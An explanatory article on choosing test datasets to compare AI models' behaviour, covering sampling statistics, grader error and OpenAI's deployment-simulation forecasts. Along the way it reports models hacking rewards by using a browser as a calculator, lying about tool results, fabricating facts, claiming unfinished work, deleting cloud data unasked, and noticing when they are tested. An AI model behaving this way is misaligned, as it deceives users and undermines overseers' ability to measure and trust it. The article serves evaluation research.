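# Choosing a Test Dataset for Comparing the Behaviour of Trained Models

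## What a test dataset must do when models are compared by their answers

A test dataset is a fixed set of inputs, such as questions, conversations or tasks, that an evaluator gives to two or more trained AI models to compare their answers. Developers make such comparisons when they update a chatbot or fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower material), and outsiders can make them too if they can send the models questions. The choice of inputs matters because a habit appears only in answers to inputs that elicit it.

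Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, made this kind of comparison between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a newer preview. They gave both versions 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Another language model listed the differences between the two replies to each prompt, and the researchers grouped the recurring differences into general claims. One difference was the use of tables, which the researchers had not set out to look for. By direct count, tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation roughly doubled, from 5.2% to 11.1%. A standard set of coding and knowledge questions would have missed both changes.

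The arithmetic below uses a simpler version of the case. An old model and a new model answer the same 1,000 prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) marks the replies that show a particular behaviour. The prevalence of that behaviour is the share of each model's replies that are marked.

### Where error enters

The target population is all the inputs the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as next month's user requests. Those requests do not exist yet, so the evaluator selects the test dataset from a collection, a larger body of existing inputs such as last month's logs or WildChat. Each input in the test dataset is an item. Sometimes the evaluator chooses a few items, called a subset, to represent the whole of a large collection.

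A collection can misrepresent the target population because of what it leaves out. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and any conversation with a file attached. They say that their rates best describe this filtered set. More data from the same source would not help, because no sample size can overcome bias in the list from which a sample is drawn (*Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, 2020). The test dataset can in turn differ from the collection, by chance if the evaluator selects items at random, or because of the evaluator's preferences if not. A subset of the test dataset may also reproduce the full result for the models used to choose it but not for a new model.

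Then there is the grader. Suppose it catches 90% of the replies that show a behaviour and wrongly flags 2% of those that do not. If the true prevalence is 1%, it will flag about 2.9% of replies, most of them false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general relation. Write θ for the true prevalence, q₁ for the chance that the grader flags a reply that has the behaviour, and q₀ for the chance that it passes a reply that lacks it. The expected share of flagged replies is then

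p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

so the measured rate is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. Solving for θ gives the correction, (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), with q₀ and q₁ estimated from replies that people have labelled. In a comparison of two models the constant term cancels, provided the grader errs equally often on both. The gap between them still shrinks by the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.88 in this example, so a true difference of 4 points would appear as about 3.5.

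### Abnormal compared with what?

A reply is abnormal only relative to some reference, and the choice of reference can change the size of the finding. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on subtly harmful medical advice and then gave it 35 plainly harmful requests. The fine-tuned model refused 62% of the time, compared with 87% for the original model and 79% for a copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice. The fall is therefore 25 points against the original and 16 against the copy. Kaplan preferred to compare against the copy, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, although with 35 questions the 8-point difference between the original and the copy is within the noise.

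The natural reference for an updated model is its earlier version, but comparing the two cannot reveal a fault that they share. Comparison with a group of similar models can reveal such a fault if it is peculiar to one developer, though not if the whole group has it. Such a group is also the only behavioural reference available when a model has no predecessor. A written rule does not depend on other models, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. Williams and colleagues, for example, wrote grader instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about the use of tools.

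Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model gives different replies to the same prompt on different runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran one unmodified model twice on 40 mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31. A simple check is to put two samples from one model through the whole comparison as if they came from two models. The samples are interchangeable, so the true difference is zero even if the grader is biased, and any difference that appears is noise.

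In the drift study, Kaplan applied the check to 40 model set-ups, each answering 180 questions about self-interest twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. On such a test, a gap of 2 or 3 points between an old and a new version is weak evidence of change.

The check misses error that comes from the choice of grader. Kaplan had one grader score the same replies twice, and the grader contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, replaced one grader with another and traced 44% of the variance on a safety benchmark to the choice of grader, and another 17% to graders disagreeing about particular items. The two results are compatible because a grader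 can be consistent and still idiosyncratic. Messing's simulations show that adding items does not reduce the error from a grader's idiosyncrasies.

### Three jobs

People use a test dataset to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment, to rank models, or to find differences between models that nobody had listed beforehand.

Estimating prevalence, ranking models and discovery call for different test items. To estimate prevalence, the evaluator needs each kind of input in roughly the proportion in which users will send it, including the many routine requests on which nothing goes wrong. Those requests are nearly useless for ranking, because an item on which every model does equally well cannot distinguish between the models. Discovery requires varied items and a way of reading the replies that is not tied to a checklist.

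A dataset built for one purpose can work poorly for another. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and these are useful for stress-testing. Williams and colleagues tested whether such prompts could also predict if a given misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next release. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. A uniform sample of ordinary traffic was right 92% of the time on the same categories.

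Prompts from ordinary traffic can fail to reveal a trait. Kempf and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected this on prompts from WildChat, the same source that had revealed the preview's tendency to use tables. They later found that only a few of the prompts gave the model occasion to show the assumption, and that even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently. An evaluator who suspected the trait could write prompts to bring it out, but the share of replies showing it would then reflect how the evaluator wrote the prompts, so it would not measure how often users encounter the trait.

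### What "representative" can mean

Evaluators often defend a test dataset by calling it representative. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found that writers used the word in several incompatible senses, sometimes as praise without any supporting argument. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) apply these senses to modern datasets in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Four of the senses matter for comparing models.

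Suppose 90% of the prompts in a collection are in English, and a model misbehaves on 2% of those and 12% of the rest. The overall rate is 3%. A test dataset that is a miniature of the collection keeps the 90:10 split and gives about 3%, but only ten of its 100 items are not in English. A dataset built for coverage includes a useful number of every kind of item, perhaps 50 in English and 50 in other languages. It shows the weakness in other languages far more clearly, but its raw average of 7% is too high as an estimate for the collection. A third option is a dataset of typical cases, for which the evaluator groups similar prompts and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group. This suits a quick overview of the collection, but it drops the odd prompts at the edges, where unusual behaviour may well occur.

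The remaining sense concerns how the items were drawn. If every item had a known chance of selection above zero, the evaluator can weight the answers to undo any imbalance, even if the chances were unequal. For the 50:50 dataset, this gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, which is the correct figure.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how statisticians moved towards this last sense. Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an approximate miniature of the population. An exact miniature is impossible, since it would have to match the population on all variables and all their combinations, and nobody can check them all. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*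 takes the contrary view, that representativeness is not a property of a technique, because a random draw can be lopsided and a hand-picked set can happen to match. This is true of any single draw, but when each item's chance of selection is known, the evaluator can estimate how lopsided a draw is likely to be, which isn't possible with a hand-picked set.

### How far chance moves a rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a rate in a random sample and the rate in the collection it came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of n independently drawn items. If 5% of 1,000 replies show a behaviour, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the error takes four times as many items, and much rarer behaviours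 need far larger samples.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. A model tends to succeed or fail together on several questions about one passage, or on one question translated into ten languages. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

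The test dataset should also be independent of the models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists independence first among the conditions that suffice for generalising a test score to new data, before random sampling and adequate size. A model that saw the items in training violates this condition. Choosing items because one of the compared models failed on them is a milder violation, and it makes that model's failure rate look worse than it is. Even when all the conditions hold, the standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling the test dataset from the collection, not the difference between the collection and real use.

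### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose the old model shows the behaviour on 50 of the 1,000 prompts and the new one on 70. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 1.1 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But both models answered the same prompts, so the evaluator can subtract the marks prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. That standard error depends on how many prompts show the behaviour in both models.

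| | Large overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models show the behaviour | 40 prompts | 0 prompts |
| Only the old model | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
| Only the new model | 30 prompts | 70 prompts |
| Difference in prevalence | 2 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |

When the overlap is large, the difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance (Miller's algebra), and models that have trouble with the same prompts have positive covariance. The item-level marks are also informative in themselves, because the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). In the right-hand column, the new model has stopped misbehaving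 on 50 prompts and started on 70 others, so its behaviour has changed on 120 prompts even though the average differs by only 2 points.

Repeating each prompt and averaging the results also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test without pairing. Pairing their results question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. For most pairs of models Wang examined, variation in the answers was the larger source of noise.

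### Four ways to build one

Evaluators build test datasets in four main ways. They can sample real conversations at random from a deployed model's logs or a public collection. They can use a small subset of a larger dataset to predict the result on the whole. They can pick inputs on which models disagree, to avoid spending effort on items that all the models answer alike. Or they can generate new inputs, either by writing them in bulk or by having an AI agent search for prompts that the models answer differently.

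## Sampling real conversations at random

The best argument for drawing a test dataset from real use is that nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it were running a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by a route the developers did not intend. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour at the time, and someone writing tests for dishonesty would be unlikely to start with arithmetic. A random sample of ordinary requests can reveal it if the sample is large enough and the evaluator has some way to notice it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that, in practice, coverage then grows with the computing power used for the test instead of the labour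 of writing prompts.

A rate measured on real conversations is also a forecast that can be checked. If a developer estimates from a sample of last month's requests that 12 in every 100,000 replies from a new model will contain harassment, it can count again once people are using the model. This is why Williams and colleagues write in their forum post that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". A failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts can't be checked this way, because it doesn't correspond to any rate in actual use.

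Users and their tasks change between releases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives this as a reason to test all the models on one fixed set of real conversations instead of waiting to observe each model in service.

### Drawing the sample

In simple random sampling, every item in the collection has the same chance of selection, and so does every possible set of items of a given size. The evaluator must first decide what counts as an item. If each user message is an item, someone who sends 500 messages a month has fifty times the weight of someone who sends ten. Sampling messages is suitable for estimating what share of replies will show a behaviour, but to estimate what share of users will ever encounter it, the evaluator would have to sample users.

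Proportional stratified sampling keeps each group's share of the sample from varying by chance. The evaluator divides the collection into strata (groups of similar items, such as prompts in one language or on one topic) and draws at random from each in proportion to its size. In the earlier example, 90% of prompts are in English, with misbehaviour on 2% of those and 12% of the rest. A simple random draw of 1,000 prompts will usually contain between 81 and 119 that are not in English, whereas a proportional draw contains exactly 100. Each prompt still has the same chance of selection, so the raw average needs no weighting.

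The gain in precision is usually small. The variance of the overall rate under simple random sampling is p(1 − p)/n. Stratifying takes out the part that comes from differences between the strata and leaves

Σ Wₕ pₕ(1 − pₕ)/n

where Wₕ is the share of stratum h in the collection and pₕ is its rate. In the example the standard error falls from 0.54 percentage points to 0.53, an improvement that 3% more prompts would also have bought. Most of the uncertainty about a rare behaviour lies within the strata, since even in the worst of them most replies are fine. The better reason to stratify is that no small group can drop out of the sample by chance.

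Repeated messages from the same people have a larger effect on precision. One user tends to ask about the same things in the same style, so if a model misbehaves on one of that user's messages it is more likely to misbehave on the others. Let r be the correlation between the marks on two messages from one user, and let σ² be the variance of a single mark. The average of m marks from that user then has variance

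(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 10 messages per user and r = 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 100,000 messages give about the same precision as 36,000 independent ones. The equivalent number would be the full 100,000 if r were 0, and only 10,000, the number of users, if r were 1.

If 20 of the 100,000 replies show some behaviour, the 95% interval is about 11 to 29 per 100,000 when the replies are treated as independent, and 5 to 35 after allowing for the design effect. On the DROP reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller's correction tripled the standard error, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine.

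The number of messages per user in the sample matters, not the number in the logs. A draw of 200,000 messages from a service with many millions of users will seldom pick the same person ten times, and the evaluator can prevent this by keeping at most one message per user. Repeated users are a more serious problem in a small collection or one that a few heavy users dominate. If the evaluator is comparing two models on the same messages, r should describe the differences between their marks, which may be less alike within a user than the marks themselves.

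### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Logs contain only the old model's replies. Williams and colleagues work around this limit with what they call deployment simulation, in which a candidate model (one awaiting release) continues conversations that people had with its predecessor.

They first sample user messages uniformly from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message. If a user asked for a recipe, then for an egg substitute, then for a shopping list, and the second message was sampled, the prefix would consist of the recipe request, the old model's recipe and the question about eggs.

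The candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product as closely as possible. The researchers write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment. The candidate writes only one reply, so the simulation cannot show how users would have responded to it, and another model wrote the earlier replies in the prefix. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

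Other researchers have chosen to test later turns as well. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank using a language model to play customers who react to what the agent says. For each of four deployed versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in production, although the correlation rests on only four data points. This approach can reveal failures that develop over a whole conversation, but it gives up part of the advantage of real traffic because the simulator has to invent the customers.

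Williams and colleagues run an automated audit of the new simulated replies to find kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. They add any important ones, write grader instructions for each entry on the list and freeze the instructions. Their forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. Once the candidate is in public use, they apply the frozen graders to its real conversations and compare the share flagged with the forecast. If they revised the graders in between, a good or bad match might be due to the revision rather than the forecast.

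When K of N replies are flagged, the researchers forecast a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). Finding no cases in 200,000 replies therefore gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. A forecast of exactly zero would imply that a later case was impossible.

They applied the method to the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of those three models and GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 from each of the other models. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concern harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it has not done.

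Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, as the studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the results could not have influenced the second set, though it was not strictly a pre-release forecast.

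The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success. Running it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They treat this one success as limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common compared with the behaviours on the list.

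### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One was to assume that each category's failure rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The other was to forecast from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are production prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model in July 2026, that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. To turn those rates into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category between the logarithm of the failure rate on the challenging prompts and the logarithm of the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit each line to, which is very few for a line with two parameters.

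Simulation predicted the direction of change much more often than the challenging prompts did, 92% against 54%, but this lead rests on few cases. Nine categories had challenging prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 of them, of which simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of all 27 comparisons and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time.

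In real use, the rate for extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The challenging prompts did not reveal this rise, which suggests that a set of old failures can become less useful as a test over time.

The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, and any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when the old GPT-5.2 rates are used as the forecast. It is more useful to know that OpenAI's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

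The table gives six of the 20 categories, chosen to include both good and bad forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
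| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools, which covers misstated or invented tool results, tripled, and the simulation had predicted the new rate to within 5%. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation had predicted a large fall, and its forecast was 21 times too low.

Taken over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The test that Williams and colleagues had registered scores each forecast p by

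−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

where K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. The score is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed count. For each category they took the difference in score between the simulation and the old rate. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore tried every combination of signs and asked how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as it really had. The answer was p = 0.6567, or about two combinations in three, which is no evidence of an advantage.

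A few common behaviours largely decide this score. The simulation lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where a model presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is not, than it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking widened the deficit. The researchers had also registered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation had been ahead on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20). They found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes, and the correction worsened their own method's result.

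Williams and colleagues also corrected an error that had weakened the challenging prompts. Simulation still gave the better rate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they say this result is not confirmatory because they made the correction after they knew the outcomes.

They defend the method by arguing that it does best on the large changes, which matter most. Simulation gave a closer forecast than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The argument has some merit, since a developer mainly needs warning of large changes. But an assumption of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before the release which categories will be in that group. A developer who relied on the simulation for every category would have had some false alarms and some false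 reassurance about behaviours whose rates hardly changed.

### Where the errors came from

Part of the problem is a constant bias. For harassment, simulations of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave 37.6 and 36.5 cases per 100,000, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4, so the simulations were too low by 33% and 42%. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was a poor forecast of the real one, but the small difference between the two simulations was about right as evidence that little would change. Multiplying the real rate for GPT-5.2 by the ratio of the two simulated rates would have given a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real 63.4.

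Larger errors need another explanation, and Williams and colleagues looked for it by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, after its release, on prefixes from its own traffic. This lets them split the forecast error in two:

(5.4→5.2)/(real 5.4) = [(5.4→5.2)/(5.4→5.4)] × [(5.4→5.4)/(real 5.4)]

The first bracket measures the error from using an older model's conversations, since only the prefixes differ while the model and the simulated surroundings stay the same. The second bracket measures the error from imperfect surroundings, since its prefixes come from the right deployment. The two errors can cancel, for example when one doubles a rate and the other halves it, which is a reason not to judge a simulation by its overall error alone.

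Differences between the test setup and ChatGPT accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the setup had matched exactly, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. The result applies to successive versions of one product over a few months, when the prefixes had little time to go out of date. A public collection of older conversations gave less accurate forecasts, and even the choice of weeks to sample from may matter.

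OpenAI has kept using the method. It replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 before releasing that model, and later replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 it simulated. By then the company was comparing one simulation with another, so that faults common to both would largely cancel. The median error from the simulated surroundings had come down to a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and was 1.5 for misaligned conduct. The comparison suggested that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor handling of mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a statistically significant change by chance.

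The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. After the failure with GPT-5.4, this is reassuring only to the extent that one trusts the repaired software. Comparing the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened might have shown how far to trust it, but OpenAI had changed the simulation too much in the meantime for a fair comparison. Half the case for the method was that its forecasts could be checked, and a developer keeps that advantage only by preserving the old measuring procedure until the results are in.

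### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests, and the results depend on the state of systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 task records from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. To keep the simulated responses plausible, they gave the simulator the original record, so that it could return the original response if a call was repeated. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands. The simulator could also look up past tool calls with their responses, and it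 had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a judge (another model) the shared beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that cannot tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. Each aid helped on its own. The 49.5% figure is for one judge, GPT-5.4, with instructions that the team had refined in alternation with the simulator's. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge that model's own simulated tasks, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

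Realistic endings matter only as a means to accurate rates of misbehaviour. The evidence that the rates are accurate is thinner but favourable. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real records. The simulation also predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model.

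OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison of this kind. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. A flag was serious if the conduct was something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 10 flags, and the gap of 39 would be nearly four standard errors. But with this many tasks from one company's staff, many must have come from the same people. With a design effect of 2.8, as in the earlier example, the gap would still be a little over two standard errors.

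Besides sampling error, the result may have been affected by the models suspecting a test. Simulated endings won 42.6% of the time in the realism test for Astra, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that an inconsistent tool response can reveal a simulation even when the task is real, and that newer models are better at spotting one. When the company excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

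## Condensing a large collection into a small subset that stands in for it

Most evaluators cannot afford to replay tens of thousands of tasks with every new model. Even ordinary benchmarks, which are published test collections with an agreed method of scoring, can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing agents on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost roughly $40,000, with only one run per configuration. Once the collection is condensed, a new model only has to answer a small subset of it.

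A small subset can stand in for a large collection because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) examined 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language tasks. Two to seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce each combination's confidence in the right answer to each item, with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Anchor Points* was one of the first papers in a line of research that has grown quickly since 2024. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject.

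### Six items and four models

Suppose four source models, which are models already run on the whole collection, have answered six items.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
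| 6 | right | right | right | right |
| Score | 6/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

Items 1 to 3 have identical rows, so the evaluator keeps only item 1 and gives it a weight of 3/6, the share of the collection it represents. Items 4 and 5 also match, so item 4 stays with a weight of 2/6, and item 6 stays with a weight of 1/6. Model B gets items 1 and 6 right, which gives 3/6 + 1/6 = 4/6, its score on all six items. The weighted subset also reproduces the other models' scores exactly. Without the weights, models B and C would each score 2/3 and seem equally good.

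The common method does the same on a larger scale. The evaluator runs the source models on the whole collection, represents each item by the list of the models' results on it, groups items with similar lists, and keeps one item from each group. The new model being tested, called the target model, answers only the kept items. Its estimated score is Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of the collection in kept item i's group and Yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

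The estimate is accurate only if the target model follows the same patterns as the earlier models. If a model E gets items 2 and 3 wrong and everything else right, its true score is 4/6, but its estimated score is 6/6, even though the subset fitted models A to D perfectly. Such errors are especially likely in a search for abnormal behaviour, because an abnormal model is one that behaves differently from earlier ones.

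### Anchor Points

Real items rarely have identical rows, so a method needs a way to measure how similar two items are. Vivek and colleagues worked with classification tasks, in which a model picks one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the correct label. They transformed the confidences from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, then calculated the correlation between each pair of items' confidences across the source models.

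They then looked for the set A of kept items that minimises

Σⱼ minᵢ∈A [1 − corr(i, j)]

The sum runs over all items j, and each is compared only with the kept item, or anchor point, that correlates with it most strongly. Choosing the anchor points is a k-medoids problem, a form of clustering in which the centre of each group has to be a real item.

Two items can correlate strongly even if one is much harder than the other. The weighted average of a model's confidences on the anchor points is therefore useful for ranking models, but it isn't an estimate of accuracy. To predict individual answers, the researchers fitted lines that predict a model's confidence on each item in a group from its confidence on the group's anchor point. With ten source models and ten anchor points, these lines predicted the label a new model would choose on 80% of items, averaged over the six tasks, compared with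 81% for 100 anchor points.

Some of the method's errors are systematic. On the film-review task, the anchor points predicted a small group of unusual items badly, regardless of the random seed or the number of anchor points. The researchers warn that condensing could hide poor performance in rarer uses, such as languages with little training data. They recommend taking source models from several families, since patterns from one family transferred less well to others.

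### Item response theory

Many benchmarks record only whether an answer was right. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, first adapted the clustering to lists of right and wrong answers, as in the six-item example. With hundreds of source models these lists become long, and some of the similarities between them are accidental. The researchers therefore also tried item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, which replaces each list with a few numbers. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

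P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If one item has α = 2 and β = 2, and another has α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, a model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of success on each. As ability increases from 0 to 2, the chance rises from 12% to 88% on the first item but only from 38% to 62% on the second. A right answer to the first item is therefore much stronger evidence of ability.

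A single ability cannot describe a model that is good at law and bad at algebra, so Polo and colleagues gave each model up to 15 abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. They then clustered the items using the numbers that describe each one, of which there are at most 16. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies the same mathematics to successive runs of one evolving agent, treating each run as a test-taker. It also covers the Rasch model, a simpler version with one ability and a discrimination of 1 for every item.

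For a second kind of estimate, the evaluator uses the fitted model to find the abilities that best explain the target model's answers to the subset, then predicts its results on all the other items from those abilities. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so with a subset of 100, more than 99% of the results are predicted. If the theory describes the models badly, the predictions will be biased, and the bias will not disappear as the subset grows.

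Polo and colleagues therefore average the two estimates. The weighted score on the subset receives a share λ and the prediction receives the rest, with

λ = b² / (s²/n + b²)

where b is the typical error of the predictions, n is the number of kept items and s² is the variance of the item results, which they divide by 4 for a clustered subset. If b is 3 percentage points and s² is 0.05 after the division, λ is 0.35 for 30 items and 0.64 for 100. The more items the target model has answered, the less the estimate relies on the theory.

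With 100 items, the estimates of MMLU accuracy for recent models were wrong by about 2 points on average, even though the researchers had chosen the items using older models. In a separate test on randomly chosen models, the error almost never exceeded 4 points. That is accurate enough to place a model on a leaderboard, but the difference between successive versions of one product may be smaller than the error. For 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, clustering on the raw lists became less accurate, while the version based on item response theory lost only a little accuracy. The researchers recommend choosing the items again from time to time, using newer models.

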